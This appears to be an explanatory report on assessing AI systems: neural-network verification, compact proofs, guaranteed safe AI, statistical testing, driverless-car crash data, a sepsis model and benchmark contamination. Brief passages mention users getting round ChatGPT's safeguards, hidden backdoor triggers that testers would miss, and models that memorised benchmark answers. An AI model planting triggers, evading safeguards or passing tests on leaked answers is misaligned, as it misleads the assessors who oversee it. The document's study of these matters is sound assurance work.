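The assessor can ask for a list of the proof's assumptions and, for each one, a measurement that would show it to be false. A runtime monitor makes such measurements continuously by comparing sensor readings with the world model's predictions, and it hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. This works only if the disagreement appears early enough, and a forklift coming round a corner may leave no time to switch.

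### Differences between the mathematics and the program

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, the two-input network in the previous section satisfies the specification y ≤ 0.2, and its output at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5 is exactly 0.2. For the same inputs, a computer that uses standard double precision and adds from left to right gets about 0.20000000000000007, which violates the specification. An excess this small is harmless in itself, but rounding errors can build up over millions of operations. They also depend on the order of the operations, which varies between processors and software versions.

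This caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so the rules could count one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as both correct. In 2026 the organisers re-ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and required the input to obey the specification exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned its points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that answers very close to a limit can still depend on numerical details.

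An assessor can avoid most rounding problems by asking for a margin. If people need y ≤ 0.3, a proof of y ≤ 0.29 leaves a margin of 0.01, which is far larger than the likely rounding error in a small network. Some verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The verified network may also be a simplified substitute for the deployed one. For a benchmark on database software, researchers replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network, because verifiers could not easily handle the step that switches between the small networks. That is reasonable in a competition, but a company with a deadline might be tempted to verify a substitute for its product in the same way. The assessor should check that the verified and deployed files are identical.

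### Errors in the verifier

In the 2026 results, NeuralSAT, an established verifier that came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers and settled 2,637 instances correctly. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one incorrect answer, and the AI-written Vibecheck gave none.

The count includes answers with a missing counterexample as well as false proofs. A newcomer called Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. False proofs matter more, because running the network once won't expose them. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. A false proof could therefore have passed as correct if no other tool refuted it, so Vibecheck's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks.

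A tool can report "unsat" without having found a proof. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and prints "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". For some larger networks, NNV uses a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

An assessor can run a second verifier that shares no code with the first, and try both on problems with planted counterexamples. SoundnessBench is a benchmark of such problems, with counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check every step. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

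### The price in accuracy

Networks that are easier to verify often perform worse. Researchers tested six provably robust classifiers before the competition. Four of them classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Ladner and colleagues report both the ordinary and the certified accuracy of these four. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the label.

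| Permitted change to each pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the standard network mislabels about 43 of every 100 unaltered photographs, and proofs cover 35 of the 100. Few buyers would accept that many errors in exchange for the proofs.

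The timeouts make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on 14.33 per cent of its images. If most of those were robust, the wide network would be better on both measures. Certified accuracy is also performance evidence, because it is measured on a sample of images. It guarantees nothing about a new image, which the verifier would have to check separately.

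### Using a network's mechanism to shorten the proof

The proofs so far mostly concern small regions around known inputs. Running a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is overall, but this usually takes too much computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works would allow a shorter proof.

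"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and running a model on all of them takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. This gives the model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the 151 models.

The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. A transformer uses an operation called attention to set how much each item in the input contributes to the output. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest gets the most, and they copy what they attend to into the output. The order of the numbers in the input has little effect.

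The first shortcut uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the full one. For example, the proof can cover the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7 by checking sequences built from 50, 7 and 12, and sequences built from 50, 7 and 31. With this shortcut and worst-case assumptions about order, the proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every full sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. A proof that draws on more of the mechanism needs about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

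The guarantee weakens because the shorter proofs assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The models are as accurate as before, but the proofs can no longer show it. For proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better when the model was closer to the simplified account. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model does.

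Later work used compact proofs to test explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recount that two teams had given contradictory explanations of networks trained on the same task, combining elements of a mathematical group, such as successive rotations of a shape. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a new explanation and obtained good compact proofs for a large share of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation.

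The main obstacle to extending proofs to larger models is that small errors can produce a very loose bound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices separately, each error was small. But they did not know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The bound can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer can triple the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 295, even if the true error stays tiny. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel out, in which case trying harder to explain them would not help. They suggest that we may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

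*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to remove another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It describes how to turn a crosscoder, an automatically trained tool that rewrites a network's internal values as combinations of simpler features, into a proof. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single layer but not for the whole model.

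*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used a verifier to bound how far GPT-2, a 2019 language model, can differ from the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret it. The gap was larger in later layers. Special training cut the proven bound by about 90 per cent for one layer, but the verifier could handle only one layer at a time.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

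Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build proofs into AI systems from the start. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. Suppose an AI system controls a factory's cooling. The world model predicts how the temperature responds to each valve, and the specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C. The verifier has to prove that a plan meets this limit before the system moves any valves.

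Their case for proof begins with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that testers have practically no chance of finding. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports theory in general more than formal proof, since bridge engineers also rely heavily on measured materials and safety margins.

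Critics mostly accept that a verifier could work but doubt the other two parts. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that any guarantee would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In his example, the Perseverance mission to Mars, engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor would not fail.

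The essay replies that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, a proof can still use that limit. Engineers can add a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and verify only that the backup can always recover within the next few steps. The guarantee can also be a proven limit on the chance of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

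This answers the objection fairly well for machines with a few measurable variables and a safe way to stop, but much less convincingly for systems that talk to people. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that is never wrong, or write a specification that forbids exploiting human psychology. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would never be wrong, but the verifier could not approve any message. Another comment on the same essay called it "risible" to expect useful results of this kind, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last point is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks.

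By 2026 the proposal had working examples only on a small scale. In one competition benchmark, each network combines a controller, a model of what it controls and a safety condition, and the verifier must show that the condition holds in every permitted state. Across the nine control tasks, a state consists of two to six numbers, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Delgrange writes that existing methods for training provably safe agents require an accurate world model, require exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or fail to scale to large problems. Delgrange's alternative, in which an agent learns a world model and keeps checking how far to trust it, is still a research plan.

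### What the incompleteness theorem rules out

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The paper's theorem is correct, but it implies much less than the title suggests.

Let x be a record of an input, an output and a policy, and let P(x) mean the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan considers any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. For every sufficiently large n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

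Suppose it could, with n equal to a million. A program could then go through all the proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x it mentions. The program has to contain only the proof system and the number n, which takes 20 bits to write down. If the rest of the program is much shorter than a million bits, the whole program is a description of x shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

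The difficulty comes entirely from the claim about complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proof systems cannot prove such claims beyond some threshold, and adding P(x) makes no difference. P(x) may still be provable on its own. For example, if the policy is "drive at no more than 50 km/h" and a record contains a huge camera image and an output of 48, comparing 48 with 50 proves compliance, however complex the image is.

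Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. The speed limit is a counterexample, and so is any other policy for which a program can compute whether a record complies. Hasan's suggested remedy of attaching a proof to each output also conflicts with this conclusion, because a fixed program that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier.

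An ordinary network of fixed size takes computer numbers as inputs, and there are finitely many of these. Trying them all would answer any question about its outputs, but would take too much computation. Programs that can run forever, such as an agent that writes and executes its own code, face a theoretical limit as well, because no single procedure can decide for every such program whether it will ever do something forbidden. A developer can still write a particular program in a way that makes a proof possible.

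### When AI systems write the proofs

Language models can now write long proofs, and nobody has to trust the model when a program such as Lean checks the result. This makes it more reasonable for an assessor to ask for evidence that used to take too much work to produce, such as a new proof with every update of a model, or a proof that the verifier's own code is correct. Compact proofs may also become practical for many models instead of a few toy ones.

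Using AI to write proofs does not make every proof short. If a property holds only because of billions of unrelated cases, the proof may still have to go through them. An AI system might shorten the proof by finding a pattern that people have missed, but only if such a pattern exists.

A person still has to read the formal statement, and read it more carefully if an AI system wrote the statement as well as the proof. Suppose a specification is meant to cover incomes from 40,000 to 60,000, but the two limits are swapped. No income is both above 60,000 and below 40,000, so the specification covers no applications. Any claim about all the applications it covers is then trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. An assessor can catch this by asking for one application that the specification covers, and by trying the same proof on a deliberately broken model, where it should fail.

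In Delgrange's plan, a language model proposes both the specification and the world model, and a verifier checks one against the other. If the language model's description of the warehouse is wrong, both may contain the same mistake, and the check will still succeed. Someone who knows how the warehouse works therefore has to read both.

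## Measuring performance and how much testing is enough

A proof cannot show how often a credit model approves people who then default, so an assessor has to run the model on a sample of cases and count how often this happens. The result depends partly on which cases happened to be in the sample, so the assessor also has to work out how far it could be from the true rate.

### Fixing the pass mark before the count

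The developer and the assessor need to agree on a measure and a pass mark before anyone sees a result. For a credit model, they might agree that no more than 3 per cent of the borrowers it approves will default. If a poor model has a 5 per cent chance of passing on any single measure by luck, a developer who can try 20 unrelated measures and report the best one has a 64 per cent chance of a pass.

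The assessor then draws cases at random from the kind the system will handle in use. Last year's applications to the same bank are suitable if this year's applicants are similar, but another bank's may not be. The cases should also be independent, so three applications from one person count as little more than one case. Somebody also has to know the right answer for each case. For a loan, finding out can take years, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

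Suppose that 52 of 2,000 approved borrowers default, a rate of 2.6 per cent. The standard error measures how much the measured rate typically varies from sample to sample. For a rate p measured on n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.36 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 1.9 to 3.3 per cent. If the assessor repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

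The result of 2.6 per cent is below the pass mark of 3 per cent, but the interval extends above 3, so the test has not shown that the model meets the mark. With 260 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, the interval would run from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, and the model would pass.

### How many cases a rate needs

Rearranging the formula gives the sample size needed for a margin of d: n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d². The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so 1.96² × 0.25/0.01², or about 9,600 cases, is enough to estimate any rate to within one percentage point. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A rate near 3 per cent needs only about 1,100 cases for a one-point margin, but a range of 2 to 4 per cent is not much use when the pass mark is 3 per cent. The number of customers hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

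A difference between two groups is harder to measure precisely than either group's rate, because both rates contribute error. If a model approves 60 per cent of 1,000 applicants in one group and 52 per cent of 1,000 in another, the gap is 8 points. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,000), or 2.2 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3.7 to 12.3 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be about 50 per cent smaller or larger than the measured one. With only 100 applicants in each group, the interval would run from −5.7 to 21.7 points, and the assessor could not tell which group the model favoured.

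### What a clean record supports

The standard-error formula is uninformative when a test records no failures, because an observed failure rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. The assessor can instead ask how high the true failure rate could be for a system that still passed. A system that fails each case with probability p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

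By what statisticians call the rule of three, no failures in 3,000 independent cases supports a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. If failures do occur, the 0.1 per cent bound requires more cases, about 4,700 with one failure and 6,300 with two.

When a developer fixes the fault behind a failure, strictly speaking, the test count starts again from zero, because the repaired system is a new one and the repair may have introduced another fault.

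### Disasters too rare to test for

By this arithmetic, systems that must almost never fail would take too long to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours, a typical requirement for aircraft control. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

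The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the testing. Reliability-growth models use the record of past repairs to predict future reliability. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The prediction also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the observed data.

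How much redundancy helps depends on whether the programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail in one case in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one case in ten billion. But some cases may be hard for both. If even 1 per cent of one program's failures coincide with the other's, the joint rate is one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the level these systems need. Two neural networks trained on the same data are presumably even less likely to fail independently.

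Their calculation gives a shorter wait for systems that rarely make decisions. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A credit model has a similar advantage, since a computer can score old applications quickly, but the bank still needs to know how each loan turned out. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

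In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

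Safety is also easiest to demonstrate for a fleet with a perfect record. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating any improvement, which would take the same hundred cars roughly 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the equivalent figure for them is 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

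### The record of the largest driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since collected that kind of evidence with paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

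Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in the table are calculated from these. The intervals are calculated with the standard formula for counts of rare events, assuming that the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
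| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the intervals don't account for the possibility that the comparison is poorly chosen. About a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The serious-injury figure is less robust, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report, and three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

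The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones. They are the right group for asking whether the taxis improve on today's traffic, but sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, and nobody knows how many miles they drive. The results also exclude freeways, include no snowy cities, and combine many software versions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

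An outside count gives similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reviewed crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The institute reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that 64 of those more serious crashes involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That was 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 60 to 75 per cent because the count is small. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure, but the two results are not independent because the institute's miles are part of Waymo's total.

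Breaking the record down by city shows how little a small sample can establish. The institute found that Waymo had 4 per cent more crashes than human drivers in Austin, where it had only just started. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles, while human drivers would typically have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of that result. In Los Angeles, however, Waymo has had none in 67 million miles, when about ten were expected. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had around a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so.

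The record does not yet show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo says it has too few miles to judge. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died. Even if that was the only death, the upper limit on the fleet's rate would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.09.

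A large improvement would show up much sooner than a small one. If the fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below the national figure, 580 million miles of driving would give a better than 80 per cent chance of showing that its rate was lower. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo could reach that total in about a year and a half.

Individual crash reports contain details that crash rates leave out. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In one of the other crashes, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The company's comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. It counts only crashes with contact, to match how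 police records treat human drivers' vehicles.

Most other fleets don't publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and of the companies the institute studied, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The Chinese service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data.

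### Error bars for language models

Tests of language models usually consist of a fixed list of questions, and developers often report only the percentage of right answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so that testers can apply the usual formula for sampling error. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions, so a score of 84 per cent has a margin of nearly 6 points either way, and a rival's score of 87 may be higher only by chance. Testers don't pick questions at random, so the true uncertainty about a model's skill is probably larger.

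Many tests also contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term to the ordinary calculation for every pair of questions about the same passage. The term is positive when the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. For one of Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones.

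Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating error bars, two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. Testers therefore often run a test several times and average the results. In 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the mathematics test AIME25 ten times because the test has only 30 questions.

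Ten runs of 30 questions are not 300 independent cases. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that if a model gave the same answers on every run, a tester who counted the repeats as new evidence could make any difference look as significant as they liked. Miller's formula separates the two sources of chance. With n questions and K runs, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

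(V + W/K)/n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much its answers to the same question vary. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. One run of a 30-question test then has a margin of about 18 points, and ten runs have a margin of 11. Treating the 300 answers as independent would give a false margin of 6. No number of repeats could bring the true one below 10, because the test still has only 30 questions.

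Repeats help more when a tester compares two models on the same questions. Many of the same questions are hard for both models, so subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and found that, in these comparisons, the randomness of the answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions.

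Miller advises against removing that randomness by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls it, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the score less certain. The model may always get a question right that it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40 per cent of the time, which makes the differences between questions larger. An assessor should test the model at the temperature customers will get.

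### Biases too small to see in a single case

Approval rates for whole groups can reveal a bias that no single refusal shows, but only if the sample is large enough. Suppose a credit model approves 55 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women with the same finances, so that one woman in every hundred loses a loan to the bias. A test with 1,000 people in each group wouldn't reveal it, because the margin of error on the gap would be more than 4 points. With 40,000 in each group, the confidence interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the bias would be visible.

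Pairing can reduce the number of cases needed here too. Suppose a language model screens job applications and accepts about half. An assessor with black-box access submits 10,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model makes the same decision both times for 9,800 of them, accepts 150 only under the man's name, and accepts 50 only under the woman's. The gap is again one percentage point, but the interval is 0.7 to 1.3. Comparing 10,000 men's CVs with 10,000 different women's CVs would give a margin of 1.4 points and could easily miss the gap. Random variation between runs might explain some of the 200 changed decisions, but it would not make three times as many of them favour the man's name.

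The name swap measures only the effect of the name. If the model also marks down career breaks, which are more common among women, the test will not detect this because both copies of a CV contain the same break. A comparison of real male and female applicants would include the effect of career breaks, but it would also include any differences in qualifications, so the assessor would have to decide which differences the model may properly use.

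With a very large sample, such as five million applications from each group, even a gap of a tenth of a point would be distinguishable from chance, and few models would show no gap. The assessor therefore needs to set a maximum acceptable gap, which is much easier to agree on before the developer knows the result.

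## When good test results mislead

The intervals in the last section account only for chance in which cases were sampled. They don't account for differences between the test and real use, or for test answers that were in the model's training data. Adding more cases narrows the interval around the wrong figure but doesn't correct these errors.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and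 1 is perfect.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

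Much of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test if its inputs show that doctors have already started treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first version's inputs included antibiotics, so it could benefit in this way. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after doctors had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to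 patients.

Later studies fit this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. When another team kept only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. These two results, 0.83 and 0.47, are also the highest and lowest that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* mentions from outside studies of the model's first version.

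An assessor can run the same check on any model that predicts an event, by removing whatever people recorded after they first suspected the event. Suppose a credit model uses the number of reminder letters a borrower has received. It will score very well on past defaults but be useless for new applicants, who have received no letters.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the test supported the vendor's figures. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

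A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when a condition is rare. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss cases or give its nurses too many alerts. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. The results therefore don't count these patients as missed cases, even though they got no usable warning. At Michigan they were 30 per cent of all sepsis patients.

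The mix of patients can also make a model's score misleadingly high. At the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 for the second version over 198,494 visits. About two-thirds of those visits were by emergency patients who went home, of whom only 0.3 per cent had sepsis. Among emergency patients admitted to hospital, 10 per cent had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. The model is much better at separating the very ill from the fairly well than at ranking people who are all ill, which is where a doctor needs help. An assessor should therefore ask for the result on the doubtful cases alone. The overall AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, and was 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions.

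The Massachusetts hospitals ran the model for more than five months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. This gave them fresh, local data before anyone relied on the model. It also kept alerts from influencing the test results. Doctors who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the usual clinical definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so an alert can make its own prediction more likely to count as correct.

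Hospitals still need to monitor a model after a successful trial, because patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Counting alerts each week takes almost no effort and does not require access to the model's internals. A sudden rise is a reason to check whether the model has become less accurate, although more patients may really be ill.

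### Answers the model had already seen

SWE-bench Verified used to be a standard test of how well language models fix faults in software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the code and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests that accompanied the original human fix. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, after software engineers had removed unclear problems from a larger set. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

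OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some of the problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

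Leaked answers and faulty tests make each other worse, because a test that accepts only the original fix will fail a model that solves the problem another way and pass one that has memorised the fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which would add 6 percentage points to its score on the whole test. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems from their descriptions, a model that had never seen the fixes could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

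Success on an impossible question is better evidence of a leak than a high score, and an assessor can test for it deliberately. A lower score on new questions of similar difficulty also suggests a leak. With a credit model, the equivalent fault is that the same borrowers appear in the training data and the test. Testing on loans that the bank made after training ended avoids this, provided the developer had no access to them. Keeping the audit data secret matters even when the checking is cryptographic, because a developer who knows the data can prepare a model that passes the audit and fails on fresh data.

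OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately and people grade. These cost much more, and keeping them private makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. Epoch AI, a research group that independently runs *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the test "Flawed" on its page of that name. The group had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors. OpenAI found errors in 82, or 16 per cent of the set, and nobody has yet audited the rest.

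A model's score depends partly on the test conditions. When Epoch AI improved the tools and limits it gave the models in February 2026, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history so that a model cannot look up the human fix during the test. Scores are hard to compare without a description of these conditions.

### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Developers compete for the top places, and some tested many unreleased versions privately before publishing one.

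In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several scores is on average too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

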